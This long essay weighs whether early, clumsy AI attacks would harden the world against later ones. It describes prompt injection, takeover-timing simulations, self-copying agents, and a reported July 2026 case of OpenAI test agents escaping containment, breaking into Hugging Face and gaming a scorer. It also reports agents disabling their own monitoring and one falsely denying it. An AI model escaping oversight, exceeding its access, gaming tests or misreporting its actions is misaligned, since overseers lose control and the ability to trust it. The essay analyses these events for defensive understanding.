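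Glasswing has not changed how quickly most owners install patches. Many of the web server owners Rescorla studied waited for an attack before patching, and nothing suggests they would patch sooner because AI found the flaw. A large search for flaws could even leave slow owners worse off for a while, since it gives attackers more patches to study. Defenders can evidently find flaws without an incident, but some owners may still not install the patches until one occurs.

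### Prompt injection, a weakness without a patch

Prompt injection, in which text hijacks an AI system reading it, has been public knowledge since 2022, but a patch can't remove it the way it can remove a mistake in a particular piece of code. Suppose an AI assistant can read its owner's email and send replies. If an attacker sends the owner an email with a line telling the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to another address, the assistant may do so.

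Willison named the problem in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a surname. The flaw in Ghost that attackers exploited in 2026 allowed SQL injection. Programmers have long known how to prevent this by sending their own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command.

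A language model has no equally firm boundary between its owner's request and an attacker's email. It receives both as one stream of text, and training has only made it more likely to follow the request than the email. The attacker abuses the assistant's ability to act on what a stranger wrote, but the owner needs that same ability when asking the assistant to read an invitation and book the flight.

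Developers have fixed many cases. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make its Copilot assistant send out company data without the user clicking anything. Developers also train models to resist common forms of the attack, and many products ask the user to approve a payment or message before it goes out. These measures block some attacks or make them less likely to succeed, but attackers can reword the same request, translate it or put it inside an image.

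Defences that stop known attacks may do little against someone who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that attackers almost never succeeded. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Years of crude prompt injections could therefore produce defences that work very well against them but barely hinder a capable attacker.

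A model that resists nearly every injected message is still less safe than a patched server, which rejects the same exploit every time. If a model resists 99 percent of injected messages, an attacker who sends 500 different ones has a more than 99 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). That assumes the attempts are independent, which they won't quite be, but the attacker can also learn from each failure.

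The more dependable protection is to limit what a hijacked assistant can do. If it can read strangers' email but can't send anything or spend money, an attacker gains little by controlling it. Developers can also make the assistant commit to a plan based only on the owner's request before it reads any outside text, so that the text can't add new steps. Both measures make the assistant less useful, and people are meanwhile connecting AI agents to more of their email, code and bank accounts. Each new connection gives attackers more to steal through a successful injection, so the free energy available to them may be growing even as the models become harder to fool.

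## Whether incompetent AI agents would come first, and what they would use up

The hardening argument assumes that weak AI systems will attack before strong ones, and that they will use up something a strong one would need. WannaCry came before the more destructive NotPetya, but nothing guaranteed that order. The first serious AI attack could come from a system that is already very capable.

### The most overconfident attacker goes first

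One reason to expect weak attacks first is that hostile AI systems would have to choose when to strike, and some would choose badly. A blogger who doubts that AI will soon be able to conquer the world calls this the Leeroy Jenkins principle, after a video-game character who, in a well-known clip, charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning the fight.

The blogger illustrated the principle with a simulation, and warned readers not to treat its numbers as predictions. The simulation starts with 1,000 hostile AI systems secretly gathering resources. Each has to guess how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of defeating humanity, say 80 percent. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses average that with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds fall between 8 and 12. Each system attacks once it has prepared for as long as it thinks necessary.

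The date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. Across many runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and never close to 10 years. Most of the 1,000 systems had judged the task fairly well and might have won, but a reckless one had already alerted everybody.

We can get much the same result without a simulation. If *n* guesses are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average μ − *c*σ, where *c* grows slowly with *n*.

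| Attackers | *c* | Average time of first attack | Chance that nobody attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |

When the blogger ran the simulation with 10 attackers, the first attack most often came after about 7.5 years. This is a little later than the average in the table because a few very early attacks lower the average. With three attackers, the blogger saw a decent chance that the first attack would come on time, and thought an attack at least four years early was equally likely. The exact chance of an attack that early is about 7 percent, so three attackers are somewhat more dangerous than the blogger suggested.

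These versions assume that all the systems exist from the start. In another version, developers release new models over five years. Across those releases, the preparation time a model needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of models' guesses of that time falls from 3 years to 1. Early models therefore have a head start and are the worst at judging when they are ready. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a system that was typically 7.6 years short of the preparation it needed.

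Competent attackers did come first in a slower version, in which models improved over 50 years, the preparation they needed fell from 100 years to 1, and they made only small errors in estimating it. An early model whose estimate is three standard deviations too low still waits 70 years, while the last models arrive in year 50, need one year and attack in about year 51. When the blogger cut the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again, because the same mistake led an early model to attack in year 40. Weak attackers go first if their misjudgements are large compared with the time it takes for better models to arrive.

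### When the attackers are copies of one model

The simulation treats every guess as independent, but 1,000 hostile systems might be copies of one model. If that model is overconfident, all of them will be overconfident by about the same amount, and if it is cautious, perhaps none of them will act too early.

Suppose any two guesses have a correlation of 0.9, so that 90 percent of the variance is common to all the systems. The part that differs between them has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 years. The earliest of the 1,000 systems then attacks about 3.24 × 0.63 = 2.05 years before the typical one, so the first attack comes at about 8 years on average instead of 3.5. Four systems with independent guesses would give about as much warning. The first attack also has about a 14 percent chance of not coming early at all, because the shared part of the guess may be too high.

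The correlation of 0.9 is only an assumption, but a high correlation would weaken the hardening argument in two ways. Defenders would have about two years between the first attack and the typical one, compared with more than six in the original simulation. The first attack, after eight years of preparation, may also succeed, since a system with four-fifths of the preparation it needs for an 80 percent chance of success is hardly incompetent. The simulation doesn't estimate how likely a premature attack is to work.

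An early attack also has to be noticed before it can serve as a warning. If people notice only one attack in ten, the first they notice among 1,000 independent attackers comes after about 5 years on average, which still leaves plenty of time. But real delays can be long compared with the pace of AI. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a January incident involving an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model during security testing. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, had missed it. By the time Anthropic found it, newer models had replaced that one.

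### Sudden jumps, cooperation and caution

One objection the blogger answered is that AI might go from harmless to unstoppable too quickly for any system in between to attack. The blogger accepted that the argument would fail in that case, but thought such a jump extremely unlikely. Even if one is coming, weaker systems could still attack before it begins and prompt people to stop development.

Another objection is that capable AI systems might cooperate to restrain the foolish ones. The blogger replied that no system could be sure the others were rational, that people might detect a conspiracy to control reckless systems, and that each conspirator could gain by betraying it.

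Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how well AI agents coordinate. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of each other, had to convert the same system into different programming languages. Within four hours they had written self-copying malware to attack their rivals. But *The Next Ecology*, a post from the summer of 2026, emphasises how well OpenAI's agents coordinated when they broke into Hugging Face. The agents in the test had conflicting tasks, while OpenAI's agents had much the same goal. Copies of one model with the same goal might be able to restrain each other, and they would also be the systems most likely to make the same guess about when to strike.

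A cautious system might also wait until it was 99.999 percent sure of winning. The blogger agreed that some might, but saw no reason to think all would. A system that cared only about the size of the prize might accept a one-in-a-million chance. Waiting is also risky, because the system's owner could discover or replace it, or a stronger rival with other aims could appear. A weak system has the most reason to expect replacement, so it may be the least willing to wait.

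Few people want to conquer the world, so the table's row for three attackers fits human plotters better than the row for 1,000. But many more people want to steal money or take over a company, and those aims need much less capable AI. Weak AI will almost certainly cause thefts and accidents before any AI attempts something far worse. It is doubtful whether the gap will be long enough for people to respond, and whether the early crimes will resemble the later attack enough for the response to help.

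### OpenClaw and agents made of text files

The second assumption is that weak agents use up what strong ones need. This is easiest to test on agents that copy themselves, because a single break-in uses up very little. Much of the discussion concerns OpenClaw, a free program that attracted intense interest from late January 2026. It gives an AI model a lasting memory, tools such as a command line, and the ability to act without a person approving each step.

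A few plain text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that one file describes the agent's character and others hold its instructions and memories. The agent wakes up about every half hour, even if nobody has written to it. Each time, the program gives the model some of these files and tells it to read the rest. The agent can edit the files, so it can change its own later behaviour.

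The files come to about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a large model, the numbers that training produces, can take up a terabyte. Egg Syntax pointed out in *Personality Self-Replicators* that such an agent can therefore copy itself without copying a model. If its owner asks it to make a second copy and gives it access to a hosting account, it can rent a server, download OpenClaw, transfer its text files and start the program. Both copies then send their requests to the same AI company's model over the internet.

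That dependence gives defenders several ways to stop an agent. A hosting company can shut down the agent's server, a model provider can refuse its requests, and a payment firm can freeze its money. Researchers can look for security flaws in the agent program. Egg Syntax saw ways around each of these, such as switching to another provider or moving to a new cryptocurrency. Even so, in March 2026 Egg Syntax put the chance of serious harm from these agents that year at under 20 percent. Freely available models were still bad at long tasks, so agents depended on the few companies whose models were good enough.

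Today's agents can blunder. Bau Lab (2026), a university research group, studied six OpenClaw agents, one of which destroyed its own email server to protect a secret. The same agent consistently refused more than 14 variants of prompt injection. An agent that makes foolish mistakes may therefore still be hard to exploit in other ways, so "weak" and "strong" are rougher categories than they seem in the hardening argument.

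### How well AI models can copy themselves

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks self-copying into separate skills, such as buying computing power, passing financial services' identity checks, and staying on a server after reaching it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tests, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

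The models were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. An agent with those skills would be almost exactly the wasteful early agent that the hardening argument depends on, because it could acquire resources but not hold on to them. AISI warned that the tests were simplified, and thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

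Within a year, models could complete the sequence in a laboratory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working AI model on it. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81 percent. Both copied a freely available model because they had no access to their own weights. A much smaller open model copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. In one run, it spread to three more machines, one after another, in under three hours.

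The servers in these tests had deliberately easy flaws and no defences, and the researchers told the models where to find them. Models went from nearly always failing to usually succeeding in about nine months. If agents improved as quickly outside the laboratory, they would stay incompetent long enough for well-run companies to install patches, but not nearly long enough for governments to pass most new laws.

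In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) extended the concern to cheap home devices. A small model got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware the researchers tried. Models of that size could do many of the steps needed to spread but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

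Critics objected that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model in control was running elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had also removed some security steps. The experiments are better evidence that each step is possible than that self-replicating AI is about to spread.

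*Persona self replication experiment*, from April 2026, describes copying a persona rather than a program or a set of weights. The persona was an "awakened" character that people had drawn out of OpenAI's GPT-4o model and that talked about its own identity and continuity. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o to favour this persona. The persona then discussed with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, what a successor should preserve. The two models used the answers to produce 50 conversations, and the researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o on them.

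Without any instructions about who it was, the new model preferred the awakened identity to six alternatives. On a scale from −2 to +2, it rated that identity 1.38 points above the average of the others, whereas an untrained GPT-4o rated it 1.08 points below. When both the original and the new model had the persona's instructions, the original could tell its own answers from the new model's only 58 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. A version built on Llama was just as hard to tell apart from the original.

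It isn't clear how much the training contributed to those recognition results. When an untrained GPT-4o received only the persona's instructions, the original still mistook that model's answers for its own 78 percent of the time. The experiment gives some reason to think that a character could move between models, but it doesn't show that one could support itself, because people provided the money, the computers and the training service.

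A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in realistic work settings and found that the risk of uncontrolled copying was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues reported that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Someone may deliberately release the first self-copying agents. Egg Syntax mentioned one young entrepreneur who wanted to do so, and a policy analyst reported meeting several people, some of them wealthy, with the same intention.

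### Many cheap copies and a lot of wasted money

The commenter who thought bumbling agents might be useful expected them to reproduce like insects, with many offspring and little care for each. Current agents are bad at keeping control of what they own, so a parent takes a risk by giving everything to one copy. A parent with one unit of the cryptocurrency ether can instead give a hundredth to each of 100 copies, which may be enough for them all to get started. If each copy has a 3 percent chance of establishing itself, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

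The commenter expected these agents to support themselves mostly through scams and to be bad at them. They would still take most of the cryptocurrency that an unsophisticated thief could get, and would spend it on largely useless computing. They would also deploy modified copies of themselves, which would fill neighbouring niches. If these niches stayed empty, the first agent able to copy itself faster than people shut it down would find a large untouched supply of resources and could spread much further.

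This is the best case for weak agents hardening the world by using up easy targets, but new targets keep appearing. Suppose that each month people leave another $1 million of cryptocurrency badly guarded, and owners spend or secure 10 percent of the badly guarded total. The total settles at $10 million. If weak agents steal a further 40 percent a month, it falls to about $2 million, leaving 80 percent less for a strong attacker who arrives then. Once someone shuts the weak agents down, the total climbs back to $5.7 million after six months and $7.7 million after a year. The benefit fades unless the thieves remain active or the losses make people more careful.

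This protection is also expensive. In the first year, the weak agents steal about $16 million, which keeps $8 million out of a later, stronger attacker's reach. That is worthwhile only if each dollar does more than twice as much damage in the stronger attacker's hands as its theft does to its owner. It might, since a stronger attacker could spend the money on something far worse than scams, but the same $16 million would also buy a lot of security.

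Some of the stolen money could also be stolen again. The agents will have paid part of it to cloud companies for computing, but some will still be in their wallets when a stronger agent arrives. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that other agents can take the money an agent holds. If the weak agents guard their wallets as badly as the commenter expected, they could collect small sums from thousands of victims into wallets that a more capable agent could easily empty.

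### What computing costs

Computing costs limit how far such agents can spread. An ordinary worm costs its author almost nothing per copy, but an AI model needs expensive chips and electricity whenever it runs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earns money online, pays for its own computing and copies itself between cloud providers. To keep running, it has to earn at least as much as it spends.

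The cost depends heavily on the model. *The Next Ecology* estimates that a leading model needs about $1 million of hardware, too much for an agent living on petty crime, and suggests that self-copying with open models could become affordable by late 2027. The smaller models that Air and colleagues tested already run on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $36 a day at $1.50 an hour. In the example, weak agents kept $8 million from a later attacker, enough to run about 7,300 copies of such a model for a month at that rate.

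If honest work on gig websites is open to agents, they will compete for it until the pay barely covers their costs. Suppose weak agents multiply until each earns only $36 a day, just enough to keep it running. Another weak agent then can't cover its costs. But a more capable agent with the same running costs that earns twice as much from the same opportunities has $36 a day left over, enough to pay for another copy. As in the pond with one nutrient, the early arrivals keep out equally weak agents but only slow down more efficient ones.

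Weak agents that run out of money may not be gone permanently. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents on decentralised networks, argues that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent of this kind by sending it money. Its text files could sit unused for a year before the agent restarts with a much better model.

An agent that steals its computing power avoids the cost. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would then be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, of which there are still few. OpenClaw-style agents would not use up these servers, since they need only a small server and a connection to someone else's model. Early agents could therefore become very common without occupying the machines that an agent running its own model would need.

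Small models on home devices would compete more directly. The devices that concern Zhou and Freeman include cheap Android TV boxes, similar to those the Kimwolf botnet took over. Years of occupation by botnets have not kept new attackers out of home devices. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI model to spread slowly among the devices they describe, taking days to double. At one doubling every four days, it would take 80 days to grow from one device to a million. At Mirai's early rate of one doubling every 75 minutes, it would take 25 hours. The slower spread would give defenders time to respond, but it would be due to the size of the models, not to earlier intruders.

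### Removing most of them but not all

Suppressing only some of the agents could leave the resistant ones behind, as the commenter who made the comparison with antibiotics warned. Those agents would also have less competition for victims and computing power.

Suppose defenders face 1,000 agents and have two measures, such as a check on new server accounts and a filter on requests to AI models. Each measure stops 99 percent of the agents, and an agent that evades one is no more likely to evade the other. If defenders use both at once, an average of 0.1 agents survive, so defenders have about a 90 percent chance of eliminating them all. If they use only the account check, 10 agents survive and copy themselves until there are 1,000 again, all able to pass the check. When defenders later add the filter, 10 agents that can evade both measures remain.

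The example supports the commenter's caution about weak measures, but it also shows a danger in waiting. If defenders wait until there are a million agents, about 100 will survive even when both measures are used together. Defenders do best to act while the population is small and to use every available measure together. That is difficult when the measures are controlled by hosting companies, AI providers and payment firms that may never have worked together.

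Even a small population of AI agents might adapt, because agents can work out what defenders are doing instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. OpenAI's agents did this when they made backup pages after the owner of a German wiki began deleting their notes, according to 凤凰网's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026). Even a single agent could learn from a clumsy attempt to remove it and pass on what it learned to later copies through its text files.

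Near-complete suppression has worked at least once. In 2025, users spread awakened personas by persuading each other to give GPT-4o certain instructions. OpenAI trained its models not to support the personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The instructions are still available, but they generally don't reproduce the same personas on other models.

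*Persona self replication experiment* attributes this to three conditions: OpenAI controlled the model and the machines it ran on, was willing to train against these personas, and had no competitor offering to host them. None of these conditions holds for an agent that can run on an open model, because nobody can withdraw the weights from everyone who has downloaded them. The commenter's rule of acting only when reasonably sure of removing every agent would then rule out almost any action, including measures that would prevent a lot of theft.

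### Gentler ways to remove the same openings

Egg Syntax expected that people could remove some of this free energy by gentler means. If the owner of a badly guarded wallet moves the money somewhere safer, this denies it to later attackers as much as a scammer's theft would, and the owner keeps it. The money stays protected as long as the new wallet is secure, whereas a scammer leaves the owner just as easy to rob next time.

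Useful agents could fill some of these niches instead. The commenter who saw value in bumbling agents also pointed out that crime is a small part of the economy compared with honest trade, and thought most self-copying agents might be ones people were glad to deal with. These agents could take gig work that hostile agents might otherwise rely on for income. A blanket ban could have the opposite effect by leaving existing agents with crime as their only income. But someone still needs to be accountable for agents that do honest work, and there are few reliable ways to identify them.

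Another commenter suggested releasing defensive agents to act as an immune system. Egg Syntax thought the idea worth investigating, but argued that agents that spend effort on protecting people would tend to lose out to agents that only copy themselves, and that the defensive ones could change in harmful ways as they spread. Even without changing, a defensive program can do harm, as the Welchia worm did when it clogged networks while installing patches.

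Defenders can also practise on attacks made in laboratories, without waiting for criminals to make the clumsy failed attempts that *The Next Ecology* counts as something people could study. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reported that researchers built a prototype AI worm in June 2026 that could help the world prepare for such malware. Experts disagreed about how alarmed people should be, according to *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026). Such a prototype can help defenders learn to recognise an attack before it has any victims, but publishing how it works could also help people who want to build a real one.

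## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the closest real event to the scenario in the hardening argument. Nobody intended it, the damage was limited, and both companies published accounts of what they changed afterward.

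The agents only partly fit the description of an early weak system. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them quickly, which few human attackers can do. Their weakness was poor judgement, because they carried out the whole attack to raise a test score that the attack could not improve.

### What the agents were after

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit. It proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and ran the agents on virtual computers meant to be sealed off from the internet and each other. Most of the agents that caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

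Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and their methods tended to become more reckless the longer they worked.

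The agents could communicate because they all installed software through one shared service, JFrog's Artifactory, and discovered that they could leave notes for each other in it. At OpenAI's invitation, two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands in the test, that used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

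Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the research paper behind the test and believed an automatic scorer would also check how each agent obtained its flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

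Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

### How people noticed, and when they could have

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code before the company cut off their access on Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an AI-assisted monitoring system that linked several small warning signs. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were.

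OpenAI did not know either. Its alarm went off on 19 July because agents were taking over part of its own research network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they connected the two events. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In late May, an internal team saw one agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a security tool to ExploitGym and the message board but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed Artifactory, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the flaw, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

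The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents were using it to reach the internet again through another weakness, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Defenders had repaired the first vulnerability within a day of the incident that revealed it, but the protection lasted less than two days against agents of the same kind.

The earlier agents also helped later ones. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board was open, and found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of cheating and unauthorised communication. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control. Nimda had similarly used the backdoors left by Code Red II.

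### Repairs at Hugging Face and JFrog

By 16 July, Hugging Face had fixed the two flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. It had also changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. These measures should also work against human attackers.

When Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to analyse the record of the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on their own computers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident, which is useful advice but hardens only the companies that follow it.

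JFrog fixed the flaws the agents had found in Artifactory. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), from 27 July, explains that customers using its cloud service were already protected, while those running their own copies, as OpenAI did, had to install an upgrade. JFrog gives no figure for how many had upgraded.

On 28 August, JFrog published a patch for another serious flaw in the same software that let outsiders make themselves administrators. Forkast reported that JFrog's technology chief said it was unrelated to the July flaws. Attackers were exploiting it by 1 September, The Stack reported, and the US government added it the next day to its list of flaws known to be under attack. The affected versions included the one that had fixed the July flaws, so customers who had upgraded promptly in July but not since were open to intruders again about five weeks later.

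Early reports described only a small number of attackers and no mass exploitation. Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* notes that nobody knew whether people or AI agents were behind the attacks. It is also unclear how the flaw was found. The publicity in July may have led more people to examine Artifactory, which would have helped either attackers or defenders, depending on who looked harder.

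The incident removed few of the weaknesses that a later attacker could use. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face passwords in a public dataset. Those passwords stop working once their owners replace them, but people keep publishing passwords by accident, so later attackers can find new ones.

The break-in may also have given attackers ideas. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, security experts say that freely available models will be able to repeat the attack within months, and OpenAI expects criminals to refine the use of cooperating agents. Cost was still an obstacle in July. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million hours of computing on AI chips, which would cost $6 million at $2 an hour. A criminal would need less computing, because the agents spent much of their effort on fooling the scorer and because the criminal could start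 from what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made the most changes, but it announced them over four months and described some as goals. The table separates the goals from measures OpenAI said were already in force.

| 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Blocks ExploitGym from running | In force at once |
| 25 July | Stops all use of the research model behind the attack | In force at once |
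| 18 August | Announces that its largest planned training run is on hold | Temporary |
| 26 August | Requires monitoring of the reasoning of strong models that use tools in training and tests | In force |
| 26 August | Fully automatic shutdown for severe cases | Goal |
| 20 September | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Ended 1 October |
| 28 September | Safety cases before training continues | Goal |
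| 23 October | Announces an end to internet access in frontier training | In force by 18 November |
| 18 November | A central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds | In force |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes new controls meant to keep an agent off the internet even if one service was compromised. On 20 September, another internal research model escaped through a gap in the network filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed.

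That escape is the best available test of OpenAI's first round of repairs, and the repairs failed. The second round went further. In August the company was still filtering its models' internet access. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would remove the access altogether. Removing a connection is usually more dependable than filtering it, because there are fewer rules to get wrong. But the July break-in showed that agents could reach the internet indirectly, through a service that was only supposed to deliver software.

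OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, that its strongest models now test its containment continually. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge whether the new halt would work in a real escape, since the last one failed when OpenAI needed it.

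OpenAI is also putting several independent barriers around its models. If each barrier stops nine attempts out of ten, an agent that tries once gets past three barriers 0.1 percent of the time. But if 1,200 agents each try once, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent, and that agent can tell the others how it did it. A fourth barrier lowers the chance to about 11 percent. More barriers help as long as they don't all depend on the same service, the way too much depended on Artifactory.

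A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI said it had introduced them, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to public release. That is a real change from July, when the model that caused most of the trouble faced no such review because OpenAI never meant to release it. But a safety case depends on the quality of its evidence, and after two escapes in three months, OpenAI has reason to distrust its own estimates of what its models can break through.

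### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its training and programming work, but not in the July tests. It now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents needed about three days to get from their message board to Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI made this estimate after using the July records to improve the monitors, which would naturally make them do better on this incident.

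The estimate also depends on how openly the agents reasoned, and they stated their plans to cheat explicitly. At least 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of the agents' actions, but the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely people. They made little effort to disguise their reasoning, but a more careful system might disguise it.

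The later evidence is not encouraging. Monitoring was one of OpenAI's main additions after July, but agents had interfered with it within three months. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The company did find both cases, which counts in favour of its checks.

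Outsiders have had little chance to verify any of this, and the evidence that the new safeguards work comes mostly from OpenAI, which failed to contain the agents in July. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation by Wijk and colleagues and could remove information that was not already public. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The investigators had six days on the premises, could not question the main model, and had so much material to read that they had to leave much of it to AI agents. They did say that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

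It is also uncertain how much of the hardening was due to the incident. OpenAI says that many of its new training methods were in development before July, and that it tightened security partly because its next model, Astra, might be dangerous at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the strictest controls applied to Astra and to other hacking-related work. Some of these controls would presumably have been introduced without the incident. But the incident clearly made OpenAI extend monitoring to tests sooner, because about six weeks of internal warning signs had not led it to do so.

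### More incidents come out

People found more incidents once they started looking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar ones. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of these cases dated from May or June, so the autumn disclosures don't mean that agents were behaving worse by then.

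In one of these cases, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident completely unacceptable. A prompt report of the breach might have provided the warning that came with the Hugging Face break-in in July.

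METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder. Every developer could then learn from these incidents, including those that have not yet had one. But companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident that harms somebody else than one that stays inside their own systems, as Redwood Research investigator Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out.

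### What governments did

In the United States, members of Congress responded first, and some of their work had begun before the incident. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, more than two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to disclose serious AI risks and incidents.

Two more bills were circulating by late July. One, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require AI developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and undergo audits. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu and Moran, would require companies to be able to turn off their AI systems quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed both but said it might be too soon to credit the break-in for them. Obernolte and Trahan had been revising their proposal for some time. The Kill Switch Act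 was still before Congress in August, according to Forkast. Neither bill counts as hardening until it passes.

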